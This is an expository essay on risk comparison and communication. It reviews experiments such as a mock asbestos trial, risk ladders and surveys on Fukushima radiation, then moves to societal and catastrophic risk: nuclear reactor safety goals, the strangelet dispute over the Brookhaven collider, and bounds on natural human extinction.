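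Sandman also recommends comparing risks in more than one respect and admitting where the new risk is worse. *Varying Risk Comparison Elements* (Johnson, 2004) tested something similar with 309 people in another version of the asbestos trial. Comparisons that covered several aspects of the risks, such as injuries and illnesses as well as deaths, produced more negative reactions than comparisons of deaths alone. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have a reason to ignore Sandman's advice, but the additional concern may be justified if the extra information is accurate and relevant.

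The FDA's *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011) was written by members of and consultants to the agency's advisory committee on risk communication, and carries a disclaimer that their conclusions are not necessarily the FDA's. Its editors, including Fischhoff, write that even the best science gives only well-informed guesses about what will work, so they want organisations to evaluate their own messages. The guide includes evaluation methods for organisations with no budget. One chapter distinguishes between sharing information, changing beliefs and changing behaviour, so that communicators know what their message is meant to achieve.

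By that standard, the ratings that Roth and Johnson collected are only part of an evaluation. People can rate a comparison as clear and still misunderstand it, or find it reassuring when its figures are wrong. If the manager in Evanston wants residents to know how large the risk is, a better test would be to show a few of them the comparison and ask how many extra cancers they expect in the town. If they answered seven, the comparison would need more work, even if they liked it.

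## What comparisons do to perceived risk

Someone who hears a risk comparison may understand the number better, feel less at risk, or judge the risk acceptable, and any of these can happen without the others. A resident of Evanston might learn that the plant's worst-case risk is two in a million, find that alarming, and accept it anyway because the plant provides the family's income. Another might stop worrying when the manager compares the risk to that of being struck by lightning, without knowing the number.

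*Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1993) proposes seven criteria for messages about the size of a risk. Understanding a message and agreeing with it are separate criteria. Another is whether people who face a higher dose perceive a greater risk. A message that calmed everyone would fail this criterion, because people with a lot of radon in their homes ought to be worried.

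### The mock asbestos trial

Slovic and colleagues ran a mock asbestos trial with 117 jurors, recruited through an advertisement in a community newspaper. All the jurors learned that three years at the school carried a lifetime risk of 0.23 deaths per million students.

One group received only that number. A second group also saw the company's table, which compared the risk from asbestos with the risks from peanut butter and brick houses, and read Dr. Davis's reassuring statement about it. The remaining jurors saw all of this and then read a reply from Dr. Stewart, a fictitious expert for the school. All the jurors rated the risk from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) and gave a verdict.

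| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Mean perceived risk | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The number, the table and Davis's statement | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| All of the above and Stewart's reply | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons lowered perceived risk by about one point and the share of guilty verdicts by 24 percentage points when nobody challenged them, but both effects almost disappeared when Stewart replied.

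The verdict is the closest of these measures to a judgment of acceptability, though it also involves blame. The experiment did not measure understanding, so it cannot show whether a juror who rated the risk 2 instead of 4 grasped what 0.23 in a million means or simply trusted Davis.

The jurors who had received only the number later saw the table too, and their mean rating fell to 2.13 when they answered again. Of the 30, 21 lowered their rating and nobody raised it, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. The guilty share fell from 54% to 45%. (Two people are less than 7% of 30, so some jurors presumably gave no verdict.) Some of those who still voted guilty may have wanted to stand by the verdict they had just given. These jurors also seem to have seen the table without Davis's statement, so that statement may account for part of the larger drop in the other group.

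Stewart replied that the average reading might understate the exposure during repairs. Stewart also rejected the acceptability argument, citing benefits, safer alternatives and the children's lack of choice, and added, as a parent, that there was no reason to expose children unnecessarily to even a theoretical risk. Because the reply combined these points, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It also can't show whether Stewart gained an advantage from speaking last, since no group heard Davis respond.

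Stewart conceded that the risk might be very low, and only the point about repairs suggested that it was larger than the table showed. Yet the jurors' ratings of the risk rose again, along with their guilty verdicts. They may have taken the point about repairs seriously, but people asked how high a risk is may also partly answer a different question, such as whether anyone should have to put up with it. If so, ratings of perceived risk can change even when people's estimates of the probability do not.

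The groups were also small, so the 24-point difference in verdicts has a 95% margin of error of about 25 points either way. The true effect could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 50 points. The evidence for an effect on perceived risk is stronger (p < 0.01). Slovic and colleagues advised caution about both results because the trial was artificial and the arguments were brief.

### Position on a risk ladder

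The designer of a risk ladder can make a hazard look more threatening without changing any of the figures. Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994), in *High Risk or Low*, ran two experiments in which New Jersey homeowners imagined that a test had found a given level of radon or asbestos in their homes. The homeowners read a brochure with a ladder that showed this level either a quarter or three-quarters of the way up. They perceived a greater threat in both experiments when the same level appeared higher on the ladder, but its position significantly affected whether they intended to do anything about it in only one.

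Baker (1995), in *How Location and an Action Standard on a Risk Ladder*, repeated the test with 78 US Air Force employees. Baker invented a hazard called fibronite so that existing fears of asbestos wouldn't influence the answers. Participants again perceived more risk when their level was higher on the ladder. With 39 people at each position, only a fairly large difference, of nearly half a standard deviation or more, would be significant at the usual 5% level, and small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

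This effect may come from a reasonable inference. The researchers moved a level up the page by shifting the whole ladder, which left more lower levels in view. A homeowner who sees that most of the listed levels are lower might conclude that the house has an unusually high reading. Baker reports that in earlier research, people who saw no ladder reacted as though any amount of the substance was serious, perhaps because they couldn't tell which results were unusual. But the homeowner's conclusion depends on which levels the designer chose to list. A company that lists ten hazards larger than its own will appear at the bottom of the ladder whatever the size of its risk.

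A familiar comparison on a risk ladder can help people understand it. *Using a Familiar Risk Comparison Within a Risk Ladder* (Keller, 2011) reports that earlier experiments found this especially helps people who are poor with numbers. In one, 257 members of the public saw a ladder for radon at a low, medium or high level, and some also saw the equivalent risk from smoking. Without the smoking comparison, people who were poor with numbers distinguished between the three levels much less than people who were good with them, but with it both groups generally told the levels apart. The evidence is modest, since the result was only just significant (p < 0.045) and each combination of conditions had about 21 people on average.

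In that experiment, an effective comparison would have made people with high radon levels feel more at risk. Checking for that effect is a fairer test of understanding than checking whether people calm down.

However, readers may not pay much attention to the other hazards on a risk ladder. Hess, Visschers and colleagues (2011), in *How do people perceive graphical risk communication?*, tracked the eye movements of 47 people and found that they looked mostly at the risk in question and less at the ones listed for reference. Some of a ladder's influence may therefore come from where the risk is placed on the page.

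A display can also make people more cautious while teaching them less about the risk. In *Designing Graphs to Communicate Risks*, Stone, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2017) gave 296 students graphs of the chance that construction workers on a former army base would come across unexploded ammunition. One graph showed only the workers exposed to it, and the other showed them as a share of all the workers at risk. The first graph made the chance seem larger and frightened students more, which made their decisions more cautious, but it also left them with a poorer understanding of the size of the risk.

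### Radiation in food after Fukushima

A much larger experiment did measure understanding, perceived risk and acceptance separately. *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides* (Murakami, Nakatani and Oki, 2016) surveyed 9,249 people in Fukushima, Tokyo and Osaka about radioactive caesium in food. In December 2015, when the survey took place, nearly five years after the reactor accident, this caesium gave people at most 0.0016 mSv a year, less than a thousandth of their natural dose.

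Some participants saw only the dose in their prefecture. Others also saw one of 14 additions, mostly comparisons with things such as a flight to New York or smoking. The table gives odds ratios for six of these additions. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of giving a given answer were twice as high as among people who saw only the dose. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

| Added to the dose | Felt they understood the risk | Judged its size correctly | Thought it was large | Accepted it |
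|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety standard | 2.12* | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Natural radiation | 2.25* | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Doses in other prefectures | 2.02* | 0.81 | 1.38* | 0.99 |
| Smoking | 3.08* | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Cancer risk, with no comparison | 2.25* | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.32* |
| Cancer risk and smoking | 2.81* | 1.55* | 0.90 | 1.16 |

To test understanding, Murakami and colleagues asked people how the chance of dying from a year's exposure to caesium compared with the yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident. The correct answer, about one thousandth, was one of five options. Between 26% and 42% of people chose it, depending on their location and the information they received, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

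All 14 additions made people much more likely to feel they understood the risk, but only the combination of cancer risk and smoking clearly improved their answers about its size. None significantly reduced the share who thought the risk was large, and two increased it.

Acceptance hardly changed. The only two additions that significantly increased it were the cancer risk with no comparison and a statement that studies had not found clear health effects below 100 mSv. Even these two increases may be due to chance. Apart from the question about feeling informed, Murakami and colleagues made 70 tests of the additions, and five were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce three or four. The strongest of the five was the improvement in understanding from adding cancer risk and smoking.

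The questions had weaknesses too. The correct answer about traffic accidents was also the smallest option, so anything that lowered people's estimates would have looked like better understanding. Participants could accept the risk only by choosing an answer that contained a comparison, such as that the risk was lower than those from other factors, so anyone who accepted it for a different reason had no suitable answer.

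Trust was more closely related to acceptance than any comparison was. People who trusted the central government had twice the odds of accepting the risk and about a third lower odds of thinking it was large. This correlation doesn't show that gaining people's trust would make them accept the risk. *Social Perception of Natural Background Radiation*, a 2026 survey of 481 people, also found that people with low trust in institutions perceived a higher risk from natural radiation. The comparisons in Japan didn't affect whether people thought the information was accurate, and this was true even of the comparison with smoking, a type that the 1988 manual for plant managers ranked last.

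The survey also found that some people perceived more risk but accepted it more readily. Compared with residents of Osaka, people in Fukushima who had not evacuated had 2.8 times the odds of calling the risk large, but also 1.5 times the odds of accepting it. Murakami and colleagues suggest that these Fukushima residents had no choice but to adapt.

### Vaccines and Covid-19

*Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* (Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 8,998 adults in the United States and Britain. In the summer of 2021, the researchers asked them whether they would take a hypothetical vaccine with a very small risk of serious blood clots. They randomly assigned each person to see that risk alone, alongside deaths from motor vehicles, or alongside deaths from Covid-19.

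Without a comparison, 65% said they would take the vaccine. The motor vehicle comparison raised this by 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to 4.7. The Covid comparison raised it by 0.8 points, which was not significant. Adding the words "very low risk" raised it by 3.0 points. Ratings of the vaccine's safety followed a similar pattern, so feeling safer probably explains part of the effect.

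Sudharsanan and colleagues expected the Covid comparison to work better, because it concerned the disease the vaccine was meant to prevent and involved a much higher death rate. But the two comparisons differed by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that familiar, unrelated risks make better comparisons.

Being willing to take a vaccine is close to accepting its risk, though participants only stated their intentions. People offered a vaccine can also expect to benefit from it and are free to refuse it. Neighbours of a chemical plant may have neither advantage, so a comparison might persuade fewer of them. Even if the effect were the same, a comparison would change about one mind in 42. That could matter to a health agency addressing millions of people, but a plant manager would hardly notice it at a public meeting.

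*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews in Britain and surveys of 5,520 people there about ways to present a person's own risk from the disease. People found the likelihoods of unrelated risks less helpful than descriptions of people of different ages and states of health who faced higher or lower risks from Covid itself. Those descriptions let readers see where they stand without comparing Covid with an unrelated risk such as a car accident. But the survey in Japan suggests that a comparison people find helpful may not teach them much.

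### How well do comparisons persuade?

Comparisons do little to persuade people to accept a risk. The vaccine trial found a gain of at most a few percentage points, and the Japanese survey found no reliable gain from any comparison. The mock trial found a much larger effect on verdicts, but it had so few jurors that only a difference of roughly that size could have been statistically significant. If the true effect was 5 percentage points, the experiment would have either missed it or greatly overestimated it.

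Comparisons can make people feel less at risk, as they did for the jurors, but not reliably. They didn't in Japan, and in Johnson's 2004 experiment they didn't significantly reduce estimates of a factory's risk. The jurors may have been reassured because they were new to the case and saw five other hazards together with a confident expert. The Japanese participants had been hearing about radiation for nearly five years, and most of the comparisons they saw were only a sentence or two long.

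A company in a real dispute is also likely to face someone like Stewart. Its comparison may keep some of its effect if the company answers criticisms in advance, which Johnson found gave some protection in a repeat of the trial. But the company would still need another argument for accepting the risk.

A juror could fully understand what 0.23 in a million means and still think the company should have used something safer, so the success of Stewart's reply doesn't show that jurors were irrational either.

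### Why practitioners moved on

Fischhoff's 1995 essay on twenty years of risk communication describes a series of stages that communicators go through. At first they think they only have to get the numbers right, then that they have to tell people the numbers, and then that they have to explain them. When people still object, communicators try showing them that they have accepted similar risks before. In later stages, communicators show people that they are getting a good deal, treat them with respect, and make them partners in managing the risk. Each stage adds to the earlier ones, so communicators still need accurate numbers at the end. Fischhoff admits that this history is speculative, since nobody had documented it systematically.

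The comparison stage appeals to communicators because people who understand the size of a risk and still object to it can seem inconsistent. Fischhoff thinks wanting consistency is legitimate, but that little follows from most comparisons because people weigh benefits as well as risks. Communicators who overlook this may conclude that the public wants zero risk, though Fischhoff finds little systematic evidence of this. Some people may overlook a small benefit they receive, but telling them about it would address that separate mistake better than another comparison.

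This is why the next stage covers benefits as well as risks. In Evanston, the company could offer lower local taxes, jobs or a reduction in some other risk, and explain what each neighbour would gain. If it could not make the exchange worthwhile for the people exposed, it might have to redesign the plant.

Making neighbours into partners goes further, because they can also supply information. They know how much time they spend outdoors and may have good reasons to doubt an evacuation plan. Fischhoff suggests inviting them to learn about a plant and perhaps join a standing advisory committee, ideally before any dispute. Fischhoff still expects some conflict even then, and thinks communicators should not cover it up when people are getting a bad deal.

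## From risk to one person to risk to everyone

The manager in Evanston compares the plant's emissions with driving by the risk each poses to one resident, which leaves out how many people could die at once. That omission hardly matters in Evanston, where any cancers would occur one at a time, but it matters a great deal for a hazard that could kill a whole town.

Suppose an island of one million people faces two hazards. Polluted air kills one islander a year, on average. A gas store has a one-in-a-million chance each year of exploding and killing everyone. Each hazard gives each islander a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, so islanders who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to fear one more than the other. But over a century, the air would kill about 100 people, while the gas store would probably kill nobody but would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone.

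A probability that is trivial for one person may be serious for a large population, even when the deaths are separate. Hardly anyone would change their plans to avoid a one in 100 million chance of dying each year. But if everyone alive faced that risk, about 80 people would die of it each year. If everyone could only die together, one in 100 million would be the yearly chance of human extinction.

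### Frequency and number killed

The air and the gas store each cause one expected death a year. To show the difference between them, analysts plot *F*(*N*), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people, against *N*. Expected deaths are the area under this curve:

expected deaths per year = *F*(1) + *F*(2) + *F*(3) + …

An accident that kills three people counts once in each of the first three terms, so the sum counts every death once. For the polluted air, *F*(1) is 1 and the other terms are zero. For the gas store, every term up to *F*(1,000,000) is one in a million. Both sums come to 1, but the curve for the polluted air is tall and narrow, while the curve for the gas store is low and long.

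A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart and require the curve for a plant to stay below it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses a single point on such a chart as a criterion for industrial sites, which is that an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more often than once in 5,000 years. If a limit line allows accidents ten times as deadly to happen a tenth as often, the regulator is treating large and small accidents alike, while a steeper line sets a stricter limit on large ones.

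### Is one disaster worse than many separate deaths?

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), an assessment of American nuclear plants also known as WASH-1400, compares an accident that kills one person every year with one that kills 10,000 people every 10,000 years. The average yearly toll is the same, but the study observes that society generally tolerates the large accident less. It suggests that people may treat any possible disaster as if it were likely.

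If that is the whole explanation, people are misjudging the probability, and better information should change their minds. But they may also doubt the estimate. Nobody has watched a reactor for 10,000 years, so the frequency of the large accident comes from a model, while the frequency of the small one could come from counting past accidents. This is a good reason to use a wider range of probabilities for the large accident, but not to count each death in it as worse.

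In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) argues that a disaster with *N* deaths is at least *N* times as bad as one death. Kent appeals to the principle that makes insurance rational, which is that the harm from a loss grows faster than its size. This is true of money because people who have lost most of their savings need the remainder more. It is less obvious with lives, since the thousandth victim loses as much as the first, but the argument works better for what the survivors lose. If a town loses one resident a year, it keeps its schools and doctors, and most families keep most of their members, but it may not recover from losing half its residents in a night.

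Giving extra weight to disasters can lead to more deaths on average, however. Suppose a government can afford to prevent either two separate deaths a year or a yearly 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Preventing the accident saves only one life a year on average. A government that chose it would accept one additional death a year, on average, to avoid many deaths at once, and the typical citizen would be slightly less safe.

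In 1980, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed giving slightly more weight to deaths in accidents that kill many people, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Its coefficient for early deaths was 1.2. If this is used as an exponent, as is usual, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 separate deaths. At about the same time, General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed two alternative limit lines that reflected different policies towards risk. At a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, one line allowed accidents that caused 100 cancer deaths and the other allowed only 0.1.

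British practice has been ambivalent. In HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on sites with major accident hazards, the regulator tells its staff to consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when judging whether a safety measure costs too much. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* states that HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, and asks companies to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily. In a press release on Wired-Gov, HSE's deputy chief executive, Justin McCracken, said that the risks to individuals near such sites were comparable to those of everyday life, but he still wanted planners to use the data on societal risk. His two views are consistent, because each new housing estate beside a site raises the possible death toll without changing the risk to anyone who already lives there.

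### Reactors and meteorites

Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the *Reactor Safety Study*, which took three years and cost about $4 million. Since no serious release of radioactivity had yet occurred at an American commercial reactor, the team broke each possible accident into a chain of smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined them. The executive summary compared the estimated risk from 100 reactors with the risks of other disasters in the United States, including dam failures, fires and earthquakes.

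| Event | Average interval, 100 or more deaths | Average interval, 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Hurricane | 5 years | 25 years |
| Explosion | 16 years | 120 years |
| Meteorite impact | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

This was a better comparison than most, because it covered the size of accidents as well as the risk to one person. The summary put the yearly chance that someone living near a reactor would die soon after an accident at one in five billion. That comes to about one death every 330 years among the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor site. The summary also stated that the study made no judgment on whether the risk was acceptable.

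In 1977, after a congressman complained about the summary, the NRC set up an outside group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but criticised much of the execution. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain the study had understated the uncertainty, which it had put at a factor of five in either direction. Data were scarce, and the study's team had trouble allowing for a single cause, such as an earthquake or a fire, that disables several safety systems at once.

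Lewis and colleagues were harsher about the comparisons. They found the summary's tone "soothing" and thought it had been written to reassure the public. It compared reactors with cars, drowning and hurricanes, although their risks and benefits are quite different. They also thought the summary implied that the risks were acceptable, despite the disclaimer.

They also objected that the charts counted only early deaths but labelled them "fatalities". On the study's own figures, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would kill fewer than ten people at first. It would then cause about 170 cancers a year, declining over a few decades, so probably a few thousand in all. Rasmussen's team had explained in a footnote that nobody had comparable figures for the delayed effects of other disasters. That is a fair reason for leaving cancers off the chart, but a chart of early deaths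 still favours reactors, because dam failures and plane crashes kill nearly all their victims at once and reactor accidents may not.

The NRC accepted the findings in January 1979. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the agency withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The agency told its staff not to compare the study's results with other risks without indicating how uncertain the results were. It still supported the method and wanted staff to use it more widely where the data were good enough.

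The industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most and had more likely overstated it. The meltdown at Three Mile Island came ten weeks after the NRC's statement. American reactors of the type studied had by then run for fewer than 600 reactor-years, so at the study's rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of any melt by that date was below 3%. The accident suggests that this rate was too low, though a single accident can't establish the true one. The study was more accurate about consequences, having predicted that a core melt would most likely kill nobody, which earlier assessments had not made clear.

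### The NRC's safety goals

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the NRC to say how safe it wanted reactors to be. The agency answered with a risk comparison. Its policy, which it tried out from 1983 and made final in 1986, has two numerical objectives, as the NRC later summarised them:

- For an average person living near a plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
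- For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

The *Reactor Safety Study* put the average American's chance of dying in an accident at one in 1,600 a year, so the first objective allows a yearly risk of about 0.6 in a million. This comparison is far more demanding than the plant manager's remark about driving, because the new risk must be at most a thousandth of the familiar one. The NRC also never treated meeting the objectives as a substitute for following its other rules.

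But the first objective doesn't depend on how many people live near a plant. Suppose two plants each have a 0.5-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills everyone within a mile, the distance the NRC uses. If 100 people live that close to one plant and 20,000 to the other, both plants meet the objective, although an accident at the second would kill 200 times as many people.

The cancer objective has a different weakness: cancer is such a common cause of death that 0.1% of cancer deaths is still a large number. The 1983 version covered everyone within 50 miles of the plant. Cancer kills about two in a thousand Americans each year, so if five million people lived in that area, the objective would allow one plant to cause ten cancer deaths a year. The objective also averages the risk over people who live far from the plant and would receive little radiation, and it excludes cancers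 outside the area.

The advisory committee's 1980 proposal would have limited total deaths directly. It set a goal of fewer than two cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than a large reactor generates in a year, and an upper limit of ten. The committee based these numbers on a real alternative, a coal plant, whose pollution would kill 10 to 200 people in generating the same electricity. The NRC kept the idea only as a general aim that the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Its two numerical objectives give no extra weight to disasters.

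The objectives also do not cover contaminated land or the cost of moving people out of their homes. The committee had discussed the loss of farmland or an important aquifer, but did not find a sound basis for a limit. The NRC also excluded sabotage, because it had no way to measure the risk. Its 1982 draft included a guideline that the chance of a large core melt should be less than one in 10,000 per reactor-year. This helped with some of the omissions, because making core melts rare also makes contamination rare, however many people live nearby.

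### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people worried that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. That could happen only if such matter were stable, its specks could carry a negative charge, the collider produced them, and one survived long enough to start the reaction. Physicists had convincing theoretical arguments against the first three conditions.

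They also had evidence from nature, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If these produced killer strangelets at any significant rate, the Moon would probably be gone and astronomers would see far more exploding stars. Busza and colleagues, whose report Brookhaven relied on, used the Moon's survival to calculate upper bounds on the risk, and a CERN panel led by Alvaro de Rújula used the rate of supernovae. Kent multiplied their bounds, which cover ten years of collider operation, by a world population of six billion.

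| Evidence | Upper bound on the chance of destroying the Earth | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The panel called its result "a safe and stringent upper bound". A risk of 2 in 100 million is tiny for one person, and Kent likens it to an American's yearly risk of being killed by a shark. (Sharks kill about one American a year, which makes that risk several times smaller than 2 in 100 million, but the bound covers ten years, so the two risks are about the same per year.) Kent objects that nobody would have let Brookhaven run an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, the expected number of deaths at the bound. If a small chance of killing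 everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number, the bound alone could not show that the collider was safe.

De Rújula thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But analysts do the same multiplication for reactors and chemical plants, and anyone who rejects it here needs to explain where it stops being valid. Even without that multiplication, the panel's reasoning was wrong. It claimed that its bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years instead of the planned ten, but over that time the bound would permit about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Busza and colleagues had said that a bound of one in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, though they had also calculated one five times tighter. After Kent complained, they withdrew such remarks and improved their bounds to those in the table.

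### From nuclear waste to 10^-15

To find out how small a risk of extinction should be, Kent turned to British policy on burying radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million a year. Kent took the events in question to kill about five people. The policy then tolerates this many expected deaths a year:

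0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005

To keep a catastrophe that kills six billion people to the same number, its yearly probability must be no more than:

0.000005 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10^-15

This is one in a million billion (10^-15). The panel's bound of 2 in a billion a year is two million times higher. Kent thought an acceptable risk should be well below even 10^-15, because deaths in one disaster are worse than the same number of scattered deaths.

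Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If ten billion people were alive at any one time for the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, there would be 10^17 future lives. In Kent's round figures, that is ten million times the present population. Dividing 10^-15 by ten million gives 10^-22 a year.

The last step is the most controversial. The Board said that people in the future deserve at least as much protection as people today, but it was talking about people who will be alive to suffer from the waste. Whether it is a loss if people never come to exist is a separate question, as Kent concedes. Kent's test is to ask whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, if the survivors could recover. Someone who answers yes already gives future lives a lot of weight.

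The step to 10^-15 is also weaker than it looks, because Kent treats the Board's limit on the risk to each person as a limit on total deaths. The total for a waste site is small mostly because few people live nearby. Applied to each person, the limit would allow the collider, since a risk of 2 in a billion a year is 500 times below it. Kent also uses an acceptability argument in reverse, that society should refuse a larger risk from physics because it refuses a small one from waste. But society may refuse the waste risk simply because a waste operator can reduce it more cheaply.

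The argument about 120 deaths doesn't have these problems. It relies only on the judgment that 120 certain deaths would be too many for this experiment, not on a benchmark from another industry.

Defenders of the collider could reply that 2 in 100 million was an upper bound, not an estimate. The supernova evidence was equally consistent with zero risk, so nobody should have expected 120 deaths, or any. Kent agrees, but points out that anyone who relies on a bound alone must be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is that high. The bounds from the Moon's survival were also not especially strict, since they allow a catastrophe rate at which the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Bounds with 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

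A better reply is that the theory pointed to zero risk. Busza and colleagues said in their revised paper that the theoretical arguments were sufficient by themselves, and they may well have been right. Kent deliberately leaves that question aside, so he shows only that one part of the safety case was inadequate. But Brookhaven had publicised that part as reassuring on its own, and Kent found no sign that it sought new authorisation when the argument changed. RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000 and did no harm, but everyone should have expected that even if the risk had been at the bound.

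Kent's calculation of 10^-15 also leaves out the benefits of the experiment. Physics might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 10^-15. Kent accepts this as a possible reason to run a collider, but not as a reason to call its risk negligible. The benefits don't make the panel's bound adequate, because people who would refuse to trade 120 lives for RHIC's results have already taken those results into account.

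More research beforehand might have prevented much of the dispute. Eliminating a risk as large as the panel's bound would have been worth about $1.2 billion, at the roughly $10 million per death that the NRC uses for radiation. A few more years of theory and some cautious preliminary experiments, which Kent thought could have tightened the bounds considerably, would probably have cost much less. Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a quicker way to justify the risk: comparing it with the risk of extinction from an asteroid.

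## Natural extinction risk as a benchmark

Kent calls the reasoning behind the asteroid comparison the argument of dominant risk. In its simplest form, the argument is that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks people already face. A stricter form allows comparison only with natural risks that nobody can currently avoid. Either form can also require the new risk to be much smaller than the existing one.

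The benchmark is based on large asteroids because they seem to be the greatest natural extinction risk that anyone can estimate reasonably well. Kent puts the chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth at about 10^-8 (one in 100 million) a year. Such an impact might not kill everyone, so he puts the extinction risk at up to ten times lower, or 10^-8 to 10^-9 a year. The asteroid test is the proposal that an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent states the test using the lower figure, one in a billion a year.

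With eight billion people alive, one in a billion a year means eight expected deaths a year. It is also a million times the limit Kent derived from nuclear waste policy. The supernova bound on the Brookhaven collider, 2 in a billion a year, would narrowly fail. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell has since brought asteroid risk into the debate over AI.)

### Evidence and permission

The physicists cited cosmic rays as evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, whereas the asteroid test treats a natural level of risk as the amount someone is allowed to add.

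*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* is a clear case of the first use. It puts the rate at which natural catastrophes could wipe out life on Earth at no more than about one in a billion a year. This limit is based on the Earth's fairly late formation, because most observers would live on planets that formed earlier if such catastrophes were common. Brookhaven's safety report suggested that nature would trigger the feared disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing the natural limit by 1,000 gives a risk from accelerators of at most 10^-12 a year.

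That division makes sense because cosmic rays and colliders do the same thing to nuclei. Asteroids don't, so how often they hit the Earth is no help in judging whether a collider is dangerous.

Even good evidence that a risk is below the natural rate doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. An extinction risk of 10^-12 a year amounts to 0.008 expected deaths a year, and most people would probably accept that for the sake of physics. But they would accept it because the risk is tiny and the experiment is worth doing, and both would still be true if no asteroid had ever hit the Earth. If astronomers discovered that large asteroids hit ten times as often as they had thought, physicists could take ten times the risk under the asteroid test, even though colliders would be exactly as dangerous as before.

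### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Asteroids are only one natural hazard, and a list of known hazards might omit unknown ones. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids this problem by using how long humans have survived to bound the total natural risk. Toby Ord explains the intuition in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). If nature had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of surviving about 2,000 centuries, as we have, would be 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion.

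The paper assumes a constant yearly extinction rate *μ*, so that the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). To rule out high rates, choose a survival chance *L* so low that it would be hard to believe, and find the rate that would produce it:

*μ* = ln(1/*L*) ÷ *t*

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction rate were higher than about 1 in 14,000 a year (ln 1,000,000 ÷ 200,000), our chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat this bound as nearly certain. They have only modest confidence in the tighter bound of 1 in 87,000 (ln 10 ÷ 200,000), which corresponds to a one-in-ten chance of survival. (The 3/*n* rule of thumb for events that have never happened is the same calculation with a 5% chance, and gives 1 in 67,000.) The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and with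 a one-in-ten chance this longer record gives a bound of 1 in 870,000.

Like the collider bounds, these are upper limits, and a rate of zero would fit the record best. If the rate varied, the same bounds would apply to its average, so the assumption of a constant rate isn't essential.

The figure for the genus deserves less weight, because a genus survives as long as any of its species does. *Homo* survived the extinction of the Neanderthals, one of its species, so its record understates the risk to a single species.

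### Would anyone be here to notice?

Humans can study their record of survival only because they have not gone extinct. If they needed 200,000 years to learn how to date fossils, anyone who dated human fossils would find a long record of survival, however dangerous nature was.

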